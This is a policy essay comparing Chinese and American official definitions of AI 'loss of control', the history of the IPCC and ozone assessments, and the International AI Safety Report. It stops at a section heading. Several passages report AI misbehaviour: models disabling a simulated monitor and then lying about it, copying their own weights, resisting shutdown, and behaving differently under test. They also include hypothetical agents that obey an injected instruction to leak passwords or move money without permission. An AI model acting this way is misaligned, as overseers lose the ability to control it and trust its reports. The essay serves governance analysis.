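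TC260's government-guided *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published in September 2024, lists "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and attempts "to seize control from humans". As a remedy, it calls for efficient emergency controls on AI systems used in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. Those controls would do little about a model that had copied itself out of a developer's laboratory.

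In version 2.0 of its framework (September 2025), TC260 gave a more definite cause for loss of control. AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" and could then compete with humanity for control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the passage in Chinese and English. TC260 also proposed stronger remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers could install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported.

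The English translation of version 2.0 is firmer than the Chinese in one place. In English, developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential loss of control, while the Chinese says only that they test regularly.

On the American side, NIST's 2023 risk framework helps little with this comparison because it defines risk in general and leaves organisations to identify the dangers of their own systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines the danger precisely. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, and CISA is the civilian agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure.

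The three agencies define an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI). An incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The rules may limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident.

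| Text | Term | Cause | Who is responsible | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Issues of control" | Nobody fully understands what advanced models can do | Above all, developers of the most powerful models | Safety tests and openness about plans to reduce the danger |
| CAICT, June 2024 | AI "taking over" | Hidden risks in AI | Regulators, with help from testers | Benchmark tests |
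| TC260 version 1.0, September 2024 | AI "becoming uncontrollable" | Fast progress, which might produce a self-aware AI that seeks power | Mainly organisations that use AI in key sectors | Emergency controls and human authorisation |
| TC260 version 2.0, September 2025 | "Loss of human control" | Sudden leaps in intelligence, which might have the same result | Developers, and the people who make final decisions | Regular tests, human control at critical stages and circuit breakers |
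| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | "SI control incident" | An agent's own uninstructed actions | The operator sets the rules; the definition assigns no blame | Severity depends on what the agent did and its impact |

The Chinese wording may have changed again before the American agencies published theirs. Concordia AI covered version 3.0 of TC260's framework on 23 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that China's AI regulator was also drawing attention to loss of control.

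### What each wording would count

The American agencies' definition of a control incident covers events that might happen in any busy office. They give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so if an agent paying a company's bills moved money from an account it had no permission to use in order to finish the job, they would count this as a control incident if it was significant. TC260's framework instead describes a catastrophe in which an AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for power, an outcome that might follow from much more serious failures.

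If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an AI agent obeys it by sending out passwords, the American agencies do not count this as loss of control, because an adversary directed the agent. They would treat it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law, wrote the entry on loss of control for the glossary of Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs Tsinghua's AI dialogue with Brookings. He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he compiled one from a dictionary, a work on command and control, and TC260's framework. Under his definition, people have lost control of an AI system if it does not operate according to their intended objectives, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

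Li's definition is closer to the American one than TC260's is. Li's and the American definition both cover an agent that departs from its task and an agent that escapes oversight, and neither requires the agent to be self-aware. But Li's is much broader, because it has no exception for attackers and does not require the failure to be significant, so a simple malfunction could qualify. Li published his definition in December 2025, ten months before the Americans published theirs.

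Chinese drafters use "loss of control" for very different things. TC260 used the phrase in version 1.0 for failures in systems such as self-driving cars after improper use or an outside attack. In version 2.0 it also wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might get them from an AI model. An American would call that misuse. If officials from the two countries agreed to work on "loss of control", they would first have to establish whether they meant AI escaping human control, failures in systems such as self-driving cars, or terrorists using AI to acquire weapons knowledge.

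On the four-level scale, the texts reach only partial agreement on words. The two sides also measure the danger differently. As of August 2024, CAICT's benchmark had a category called "AI consciousness", which covered "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. Elmgren and Guest could not tell whether its designers took such answers as signs of hidden aims or only worried that the answers would mislead users. The American definition concerns an agent's actions, so a model that never complains about its situation could still cause many incidents.

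The two sides also have no common threshold for serious risk. Version 2.0 of China's framework grades risk on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The American agencies have left severity scores for future work. Nobody has tried to match the two sides' scales, and neither government has promised to act when the other rates an event as serious.

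### How the words travelled

Chinese officials knew of this danger before the Bletchley summit. In July 2023, more than three months earlier, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", an idea that TC260 took up two years later as one-click control. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, included the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI collected statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese policy, but this does not affect the date of the speech.

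The vocabulary of version 1.0 had sources inside China. Concordia AI found in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that by May 2024 Chinese researchers were testing language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". They were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. TC260 used similar terms four months later. It also classed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk, as CAICT had done with "AI consciousness" by putting it under social ethics in its benchmark. TC260 may have taken the idea from CAICT, from the papers or from both.

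Many of the people involved knew each other. Hinton and Andrew Yao both signed the statement from the scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The statement included a red line against self-replication. CAICT cited Hinton three months later, and TC260 listed self-replication three months after that. In May 2024, Xue Lan co-authored an article with Yoshua Bengio in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. That month, Zeng Yi was on the advisory panel for Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Hu Naying, of CAICT's AI institute, as a participant in the scientists' dialogues.

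In July 2025 Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At around the same time Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that people could lose control of an AI that kept improving itself. Two months later, TC260 wrote of sudden leaps in intelligence in version 2.0. This timing fits the theory that scientists influenced the text, but it falls well short of proof because drafting may have been almost finished by July.

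Most of these contacts took place outside the British and American institutes, although UK AISI housed the secretariat for Bengio's report. CAICT's citations also suggest that the institutes had little influence on the wording. Its January 2026 report cites four sources for its passage on uncontrollable behaviour, such as o3's resistance to being shut down. They are research by the American group Palisade, a trade magazine's article about Anthropic's findings, a technical paper on models that behave better when they notice a test, and a public statement on superintelligence. None comes from a government institute. The report does cite NIST's risk framework and UK AISI's Inspect software, but for other purposes.

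By then companies were also using "loss of control" as a standard category. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for AI developers on the website of the evaluator METR, lists it with cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese drafter could have found the term there or in many other places without meeting a foreign official.

Some of the similarity in wording comes from translation. The Chinese heading in version 2.0 describes AI "breaking away from" human control (脱离人类控制), which makes the AI the active party. TC260's English heading, "loss of human control", is closer to the usual international phrase. Anyone who compares only the English texts will overestimate how much the Chinese drafters borrowed.

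The drafters wanted to be in step with other countries. An official of the national computer emergency response centre said that version 2.0 of the framework "aligns with global trends in AI development", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An expert quoted by China Daily said that it further aligned China with international norms. These remarks may point to imitation or a wish to look cooperative, but Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework was mainly for Chinese readers. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks.

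There is even less sign that Chinese documents influenced the American definition. The three American agencies relate their definition of a control incident to NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, but treat the AI system as the source of the incident, where NIST's definition treats a computer system as the target. That is a natural step for agencies with long experience of computer security, and they could have taken it without a Chinese text.

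The simpler explanation, that both sides read the same scientists and learned of the same experiments, is the better one. It still partly fits Haas's theory, because he expected experts who share a literature to give their governments similar advice. The Chinese institutes probably helped turn that literature into official language. CAICT included Hinton's warning in a report meant to support regulation, and Sheehan and Singer note that government-linked technical bodies and leading laboratories are among the contributors acknowledged in version 2.0. There is no sign, however, that the institutes of one country persuaded those of the other.

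Xi Jinping used similar language in July 2026, when he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to MIRI. The second phrase matches the English text of version 2.0 almost word for word. Xi's speechwriters may have taken it from TC260, or both may have used a stock official phrase.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

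The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually concerns harm from the system itself, including accidents and loss of control, while security concerns attackers and enemies. A Chinese author can use one word for both, but an English translator has to choose each time. TC260's translators used both English words in a single sentence of version 1.0, which refers to the "safety" of citizens' lives and to "national security".

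The problem also affects names. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, English speakers argued about what the change meant. CAICT reported the change in Chinese but left the new name in English, presumably because the old and new names would be the same in Chinese.

Because *anquan* is so broad, Chinese drafters can include dangers that American officials would not call AI safety risks. In version 1.0, TC260 listed the risk that "certain countries" would use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. TC260 therefore treats American chip controls as an AI safety risk, and an American negotiator who agreed to discuss "AI safety" from the Chinese list would be agreeing to discuss those controls.

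Chinese thinking on AI *anquan* is also older than the safety institutes. DigiChina points out that CAICT published a framework on the subject in 2018, before today's AI safety community took shape. In Party documents, the call for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" mainly referred to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, according to research by Sheehan that Elmgren and Guest cite. "Control" can therefore mean the state's control over an industry as well as people's control over a machine. Xi's reference to human control makes the second meaning more likely in his speech, but the two are hard to separate in a one-party state. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI might escape human control "and therefore the party's".

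Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by describing specific events. For example, an AI agent disabling its own monitoring is the same event in both languages, whether officials classify it as a safety issue or a security issue.

### Political content

The two sides also disagree over political content, and better translation would not settle this. At Bletchley, both governments accepted that AI might produce deceptive content, but the declaration has nothing on who decides what is deceptive. In version 1.0, TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" among the dangers of AI-generated content. CAICT's benchmark had a category called "bottom lines and red lines" for politically sensitive and illegal material. Elmgren and Guest found that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested whether models would slander the Communist Party or harm the national image, and that it grouped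 these tests under "safety and values" with tests of whether models would help with cyber attacks.

American testers have taken the opposite view. CAISI counted agreement with Party positions as a fault and later used it to measure censorship. A Chinese tester would probably call a model safe if it refused to discuss a politically sensitive event, while an American tester would call the same model censored.

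This makes overall safety scores almost useless for comparing the two countries' results. A Chinese model might score better than an American one mainly because it avoids political subjects. Foreign laboratories would need the results for each category to leave out the political questions and compare the rest.

The emphasis on political content may also have slowed work on loss of control inside China. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules. In February 2024 TC260 issued technical guidance on testing generative AI that covered control over political content. The guidance also encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but set no specific tests for them. When TC260 began turning it into a more authoritative national standard that May, the draft no longer mentioned those risks.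 Even in late 2025, after version 2.0, new Chinese guidelines on AI emergencies referred to frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. So far, Chinese drafters have written most fully about loss of control in voluntary documents.

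## How climate and ozone assessments won governments' agreement

American and Chinese agencies described the loss of control over AI in separate documents. On climate change, officials from both countries have met and approved a shared account of the science line by line. They did so through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are states. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the IPCC in 1988. The panel recruits scientists to assess published research and does none of its own.

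An earlier and much less formal set of assessments preceded the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have since stopped making nearly all of those chemicals, while greenhouse gas emissions are far higher than in 1988. Comparing the two cases helps show what an assessment can achieve and what depends on money and power.

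### Why governments wanted their own panel

In 1985, scientists meeting at Villach in Austria concluded that global temperature would rise more in the first half of the twenty-first century than it ever had in human history. They attended as individuals, and most came from developed countries. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped negotiate a convention on ozone and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action.

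*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the IPCC to an argument inside the US government about how to respond to climate change. The Energy Department, which had its own competing assessment, objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and feared expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help assess the science first. An intergovernmental assessment suited all of them because it involved government experts, gave the White House more time and kept a treaty possible. The WMO adopted the idea in mid-1987.

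American and WMO officials also reportedly hoped to stop Tolba from "capturing" climate as he had captured ozone. Skodvin thinks, in *Origin and Design*, that the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of what governments should do. It chaired the IPCC's first working group on responses to climate change, and reportedly used the position to argue that no further action was urgent.

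The dates support part of this account. The WMO's council passed its resolution a year before the hot summer of 1988 and that June's Toronto conference, which called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Writers often credit the panel to those two events. The evidence about motives is weaker, since Agrawala admits that much of the process is "still shrouded in mystery" and relies partly on what participants told him later.

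There was also a better reason to involve governments. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, said that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part. The advisory group that the sponsors had set up after Villach consisted of six eminent scientists who had no money and did not have to report to any government, and one observer compared them to private consultants. The two motives for involving governments are compatible, because a government that has had some control over a report will find it harder to disown it.

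Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated officials and made them readier to negotiate. He thought the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Ripert had taken part in the panel's work, so he was not a neutral judge.

### From nomination to approval

Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, governments first agree on a report's outline, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and each working group's elected bureau selects from the nominees. The bureau can also appoint scientists whom no government has nominated. It aims for a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries.

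IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. They have to describe conflicting views that have significant scientific support, and to express uncertainty in calibrated terms based on the strength of the evidence and how far researchers agree. The IPCC's guidance sets five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". It also defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. A delegate who wants to replace "very likely" with "likely" is therefore asking for a specific change in the stated probability, which the authors can check against the evidence.

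Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft, and each government sends a single set of comments. For the 1995 report on the impacts of climate change, 700 experts from 58 countries took part. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The system had loopholes in the 1990s. American industry groups submitted identical comments as individuals, through organisations and as part of the official US review, which could make a minority opinion look more common than it was.

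Governments "accept" the full report as a balanced account without debating each line, but they "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They try to reach consensus, and the record explains any differences that remain. The report's authors also attend, and *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes them as the judges of whether a proposed revision still matches the underlying report. Governments can make a sentence vaguer or delete it, but they cannot easily turn it into a claim that the report does not support.

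The drafting is less evenly shared. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two completed rounds, and that the United States alone supplied 14%. For many developing countries, approval is the best chance to challenge how the drafters have framed the problem.

### One sentence in Madrid

In November 1995, 177 delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve a summary of the physical science. The hardest question was whether people had already begun to change the climate. Five years earlier, the IPCC had thought scientists were unlikely to detect this unequivocally for a decade or more.

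Houghton, the British scientist who co-chaired the meeting, later quoted the draft sentence as "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia objected that "balance of evidence" was far too strong. For over an hour, delegates debated whether the evidence "suggests", "indicates" or "points to" an influence, and whether that influence was "appreciable", "detectable" or "measurable". Late in the debate, the British delegate proposed replacing "appreciable" with "discernible", and the delegates applauded. The final text read, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

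"Appreciable" might imply that the human influence on climate was large, while "discernible" means only that scientists could detect it. Delegates who disagreed about the size of that influence could therefore agree on "discernible". Neither word had a numerical definition, because the IPCC had not yet introduced its scale of probabilities.

Participants disagreed about whether the meeting improved the scientific summary. Houghton thought the final version was clearer and more accurate than the draft. Trenberth, a lead author, took nearly the opposite view in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*. He wrote that Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates held up the meeting even when the count was 93 to 2 against them. He thought Houghton panicked in the last hours, when the interpreters had left and only about 30% of the countries remained, and accepted Saudi wording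 throughout. The American National Center for Science Education also says the meeting gave in to the Saudis by choosing "balance" over "weight" or "preponderance", but according to Houghton, the draft already used "balance".

Trenberth is probably right that the summary as a whole became harder to read. He had suggested a heading saying that aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, "tend to mask global warming". The meeting chose "tend to produce negative radiative forcings" instead, which most ministers would not understand. But Saudi Arabia gained little on the most important sentence, which still said that people were influencing the climate.

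The approved sentence was useful to negotiators. According to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2* (1996), Bolin told them the following July that governments had agreed the paragraph after extensive discussion. No delegation could easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few scientists. Environmentalists and several governments used it to argue for a binding treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, said it was time to "put the science behind us". In 1997, governments agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on developed countries' emissions. Houghton believes they would have faltered without the Madrid result, though nobody can test that.

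Approval also exposed the scientists to attack. Several governments had pointed out that one chapter's opening summary did not quite match its conclusions, and the meeting agreed that its authors should revise the chapter. When the revised version appeared, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. The IPCC replied that they had followed its rules, but an industry lobby, the Global Climate Coalition, campaigned for months against the chapter's lead author, Ben Santer.

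Governments have cut more from summaries when the subject was responsibility for emissions. In Berlin in April 2014, Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected to a section listing emissions by country and grouping countries by income, according to National Geographic (2014). The material came out of the summary but stayed in the full report. Carbon Brief, a climate news publication, quotes David Victor, one of the authors, complaining that "a small number of countries can block findings" on which many scientists agree. Ottmar Edenhofer, who chaired the working group, replied that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the science. Both can be right, since an accurate summary may still leave out what some readers most need to know.

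### How the ozone treaty came about

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, but it covered only research, monitoring and cooperation. That year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* attributes part of the protocol's success to a design that lets governments tighten the limits as the evidence changes.

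The ozone assessments were simpler than the IPCC's. The WMO, NASA and other agencies published the main one in 1986. About 150 scientists wrote its three volumes, and governments did not approve them line by line. Tolba's adviser Peter Usher told Agrawala that scientists had led the early ozone work informally, and that nobody could repeat this for climate because "climate change was born in politics".

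The economics were also easier. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a mainly technological solution than many other environmental problems, which put companies at the centre. Substitutes were not ready for every use in 1987, but the companies had good reason to develop them once a treaty made a market for them likely.

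The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, stop exporting to them. A country that refused to join would lose customers if it made CFCs and suppliers if it bought them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost.

### Did the experts persuade governments?

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) treats ozone as a success for an epistemic community, Haas's term for a network of experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded individuals and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Haas found that this affected the timing and strictness of CFC controls, and thought the community's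 influence on the US government and DuPont mattered most.

The membership of this community makes the claim hard to test. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram based on Haas's work, includes Rowland, Molina and NASA's Robert Watson, as well as two senior State Department officials, one of whom, Richard Benedick, was the chief American negotiator. If Benedick belonged to the community, his support for strict controls cannot be evidence that the community persuaded the government.

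Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, offers a different explanation, which emphasises the "knowledge brokers" who interpret scientific findings for policymakers. According to India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, her central argument is that knowledge and power shape each other. Someone has to decide which findings to present in a negotiation and what they imply, and political interests affect whose interpretation prevails.

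Officials could describe the ozone problem in two ways that were consistent with the same science but favoured different policies. One was a model's estimate of the percentage of the world's ozone that would be lost by a certain date, which was uncertain and might look small. The other was the amount of chlorine building up in the atmosphere, which followed more directly from emissions and made early cuts look urgent because CFCs last for decades.

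Governments signed the protocol in 1987 before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which favours Litfin's explanation of why they acted. Agrawala's comparison with climate also supports her explanation. He thinks that in 1985, when governments adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone, the case for human influence on the climate was probably at least as strong as the case on ozone. If expert agreement were enough to produce a treaty, governments should have reached one on climate almost as easily.

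Haas's account better explains how the issue arose. Nobody had an interest in banning CFCs until chemists found they were dangerous, and DuPont would not have looked for substitutes without pressure. The experts gave governments a reason to consider controls, but framing and commercial interests probably had more influence on how strict the controls were.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Agrawala wrote his history for the Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard. David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and their colleagues on that project asked why some assessments influence decisions while others, sometimes just as good scientifically, go unread. They compared cases that included acid rain in Europe and seasonal climate forecasts in Zimbabwe. They found that an assessment is more likely to have influence if its users consider it:

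- credible, meaning that the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound
- relevant, meaning that it answers a question they face, in time for their decision (the researchers' own word was "salient")
- legitimate, meaning that the people who produced it were fair and took different interests and values into account.

Each group of users judges an assessment for itself, so users in Washington may accept one that users in Delhi reject. Improving one quality of an assessment can also damage another. Line-by-line approval made the IPCC's summaries more legitimate to governments, but it led critics to call them political documents, which hurt their credibility.

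A 1995 chapter on the cost of climate change shows how an assessment can fail for lack of legitimacy. Its authors valued a human life at $1.5 million in the rich countries of the OECD and at $150,000 in developing countries. An economist could defend the difference as reflecting what people can pay, but few governments of poor countries could endorse it. That July, for the first time, governments refused to approve an IPCC report. Agrawala blames the review process, which had let the authors ignore critical comments.

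An assessment's relevance often depends on its timing. In 1994 the chair of the climate negotiations, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained that the IPCC had postponed a workshop from April to October, although his negotiators needed the results in August. He compared the panel to a Dr Frankenstein who could not feed his creature. The IPCC responded with technical papers, which took only about six months because they drew on reports that governments had already accepted.

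These three qualities are easier to recognise after an assessment has succeeded than to predict. The test is more useful if someone asks the intended users beforehand what evidence they would accept, when they need it and whom they would trust to produce it.

### Why agreement on the science did not settle emissions

Governments share a scientific vocabulary for climate change and measure emissions with methods that the IPCC helped to develop. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they also adopted limits on warming of well below 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C. Hughes notes that 1.5°C had not been a major subject of research before Paris. Governments chose the figure and then asked the IPCC to study it. Experts at a 1987 workshop had proposed, without success, a maximum warming of 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala considers that proposal a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make.

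On the report's four-level scale, governments have therefore agreed on words, measurements and, loosely, thresholds, but not on action. Cutting emissions would change how every country produces energy, and science cannot settle who should pay. Developing countries want IPCC summaries to emphasise that rich countries caused most past emissions, while rich countries want them to emphasise that developing countries will produce most future emissions. Agrawala considers both statements accurate.

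Agreement on science does not always lead to agreement on action. The United States helped to approve the Madrid sentence in 1995 and signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but never ratified the protocol. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on American withdrawal, domestic opponents objected mainly that it did not require China, India and other large developing countries to cut emissions.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of these organisations promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

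The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so a government withdraws by ceasing to take part. The United States had already begun to do so. In March 2025 it missed a full session for the first time since 1988. It missed another that October and paid nothing that year, although it had supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. It nominated no authors for the current reports, but other organisations did, and 55 of the authors work at American institutions. American scientists can still shape the chapters, but their government has given up its say over the summaries. American officials had insisted on an intergovernmental panel in the 1980s partly to get that say.

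Many of the remaining members want all three main reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those who want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Even if a government cannot change a report's findings, it may be able to delay the report until after the decision those findings were meant to inform.

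### What made ozone different

The table sets out the conditions that helped the ozone treaty, with a check for each that would apply to any other danger.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | What to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few companies made most CFCs | Every economy used fossil fuels | How many companies and states would have to act to control most of the danger? |
| Substitutes | Producers could develop and sell replacements | Replacing fossil fuels meant rebuilding energy systems | Could the main producers stay in business under the limits? |
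| Early supporters | Influential governments wanted a treaty before the talks began | No such group existed in 1985 | Which governments backed limits before the experts reported? |
| A cost for staying out | Members restricted trade with non-members | The 1992 convention had no such penalty | What would a state lose by refusing to join? |
| Limits that can change | Members review the controls at least every four years | Members cannot agree when the next reports are due | Does new evidence lead to a decision by a fixed date? |
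| Shared findings | Governments used a common assessment | Governments approved common summaries | Do officials on every side rely on the same findings? |

The ozone case met all six conditions, so it cannot show on its own which were essential. The climate case met the last condition, shared findings, for decades without a comparable fall in emissions, which suggests that this condition is not enough without the others.

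## International scientific reports on AI risk

Governments have set up two scientific assessments of AI since 2023. One is the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. The other is by a United Nations panel of 40 experts, which published its first report in July 2026. Like the IPCC, both aim to give every state the same evidence, but neither lets governments approve the text line by line. Chinese and Western scientists have also agreed on texts at conferences hosted by Singapore and in the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety.

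### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

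The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Bengio had the final say on its scope, writers and wording. Each country at the summit could nominate one person to an advisory panel, which would comment on drafts. If the nominees could not agree, Bengio would decide, and anyone who still objected could ask for a footnote or an appendix entry.

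Governments therefore could not force material out of the report the way several forced emissions data out of an IPCC summary in Berlin in 2014. But no government has formally accepted the report, so any of them can ignore it without contradicting itself. In the terms used by the Harvard project on assessments, these rules protect the report's credibility but reduce its legitimacy.

The panel's nominees include scientists and officials. The UK government's July 2025 panel list, titled *International AI Safety Report*, has professors from Brazil and Chile and serving officials from France, Switzerland and Türkiye. China nominated Zeng Yi, whose employer, the Institute of Automation, belongs to CnAISDA. The United States nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. The nominees are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

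UK AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Nine UK AISI staff and five from Mila worked on the second edition. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits, and Britain has agreed to provide it until governments find a permanent international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). So a government institute has helped produce a description of AI risk that a Chinese nominee could comment on, even though China is outside the Network. A Chinese official who worries about UK AISI's ties to British intelligence might distrust the report too, although the writers, not the secretariat, decide its content.

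### What the experts agree on

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as catastrophic risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They sorted these into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses.

The reports treat several findings as well established. Criminals and state-linked attackers use AI in real operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Pre-release tests have also become less reliable, since models more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

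The International AI Safety Report leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. It reports that economists disagree about whether AI will eventually cut employment and wages. For the pace of progress to 2030, it uses four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

Experts disagree most sharply about loss of control. The 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause it, but views on its likelihood over the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. Experts were no closer to agreement a year later. Some thought human extinction was plausible, while others expected that AI would never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

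In the 2026 edition, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to hold:

1. The system has the capabilities to undermine control, such as deceiving its overseers, acting alone for long periods and copying itself.
2. It has a propensity to use them for that purpose, either because someone directs it to or because its goals conflict with what people intended.
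3. People deploy it where it has the access and permissions to do harm, for example in a power grid or a cloud computing service.

This list makes the disagreement easier to work on, because an institute can test for the first condition and perhaps the second. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what it had done. In another experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. But these models usually failed at something basic or got caught, and the agents of 2025 lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues also found it hard to say when a model would be dangerous enough to require action, so they offer no threshold.

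Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control matches neither national definition. The American agencies would count a significant unauthorised payment as a control incident, whereas Bengio and colleagues would treat it as a reliability problem. Like China's standards committee TC260, they have a catastrophe in mind, but unlike TC260 they do not assume that the AI is conscious. They also include an AI that someone deliberately directs to escape control, while the American agencies exclude an agent acting for an adversary. TC260's second framework and the American definition both came out after the first edition of the report, but their drafters did not adopt the scientists' definition.

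### Who backs the report

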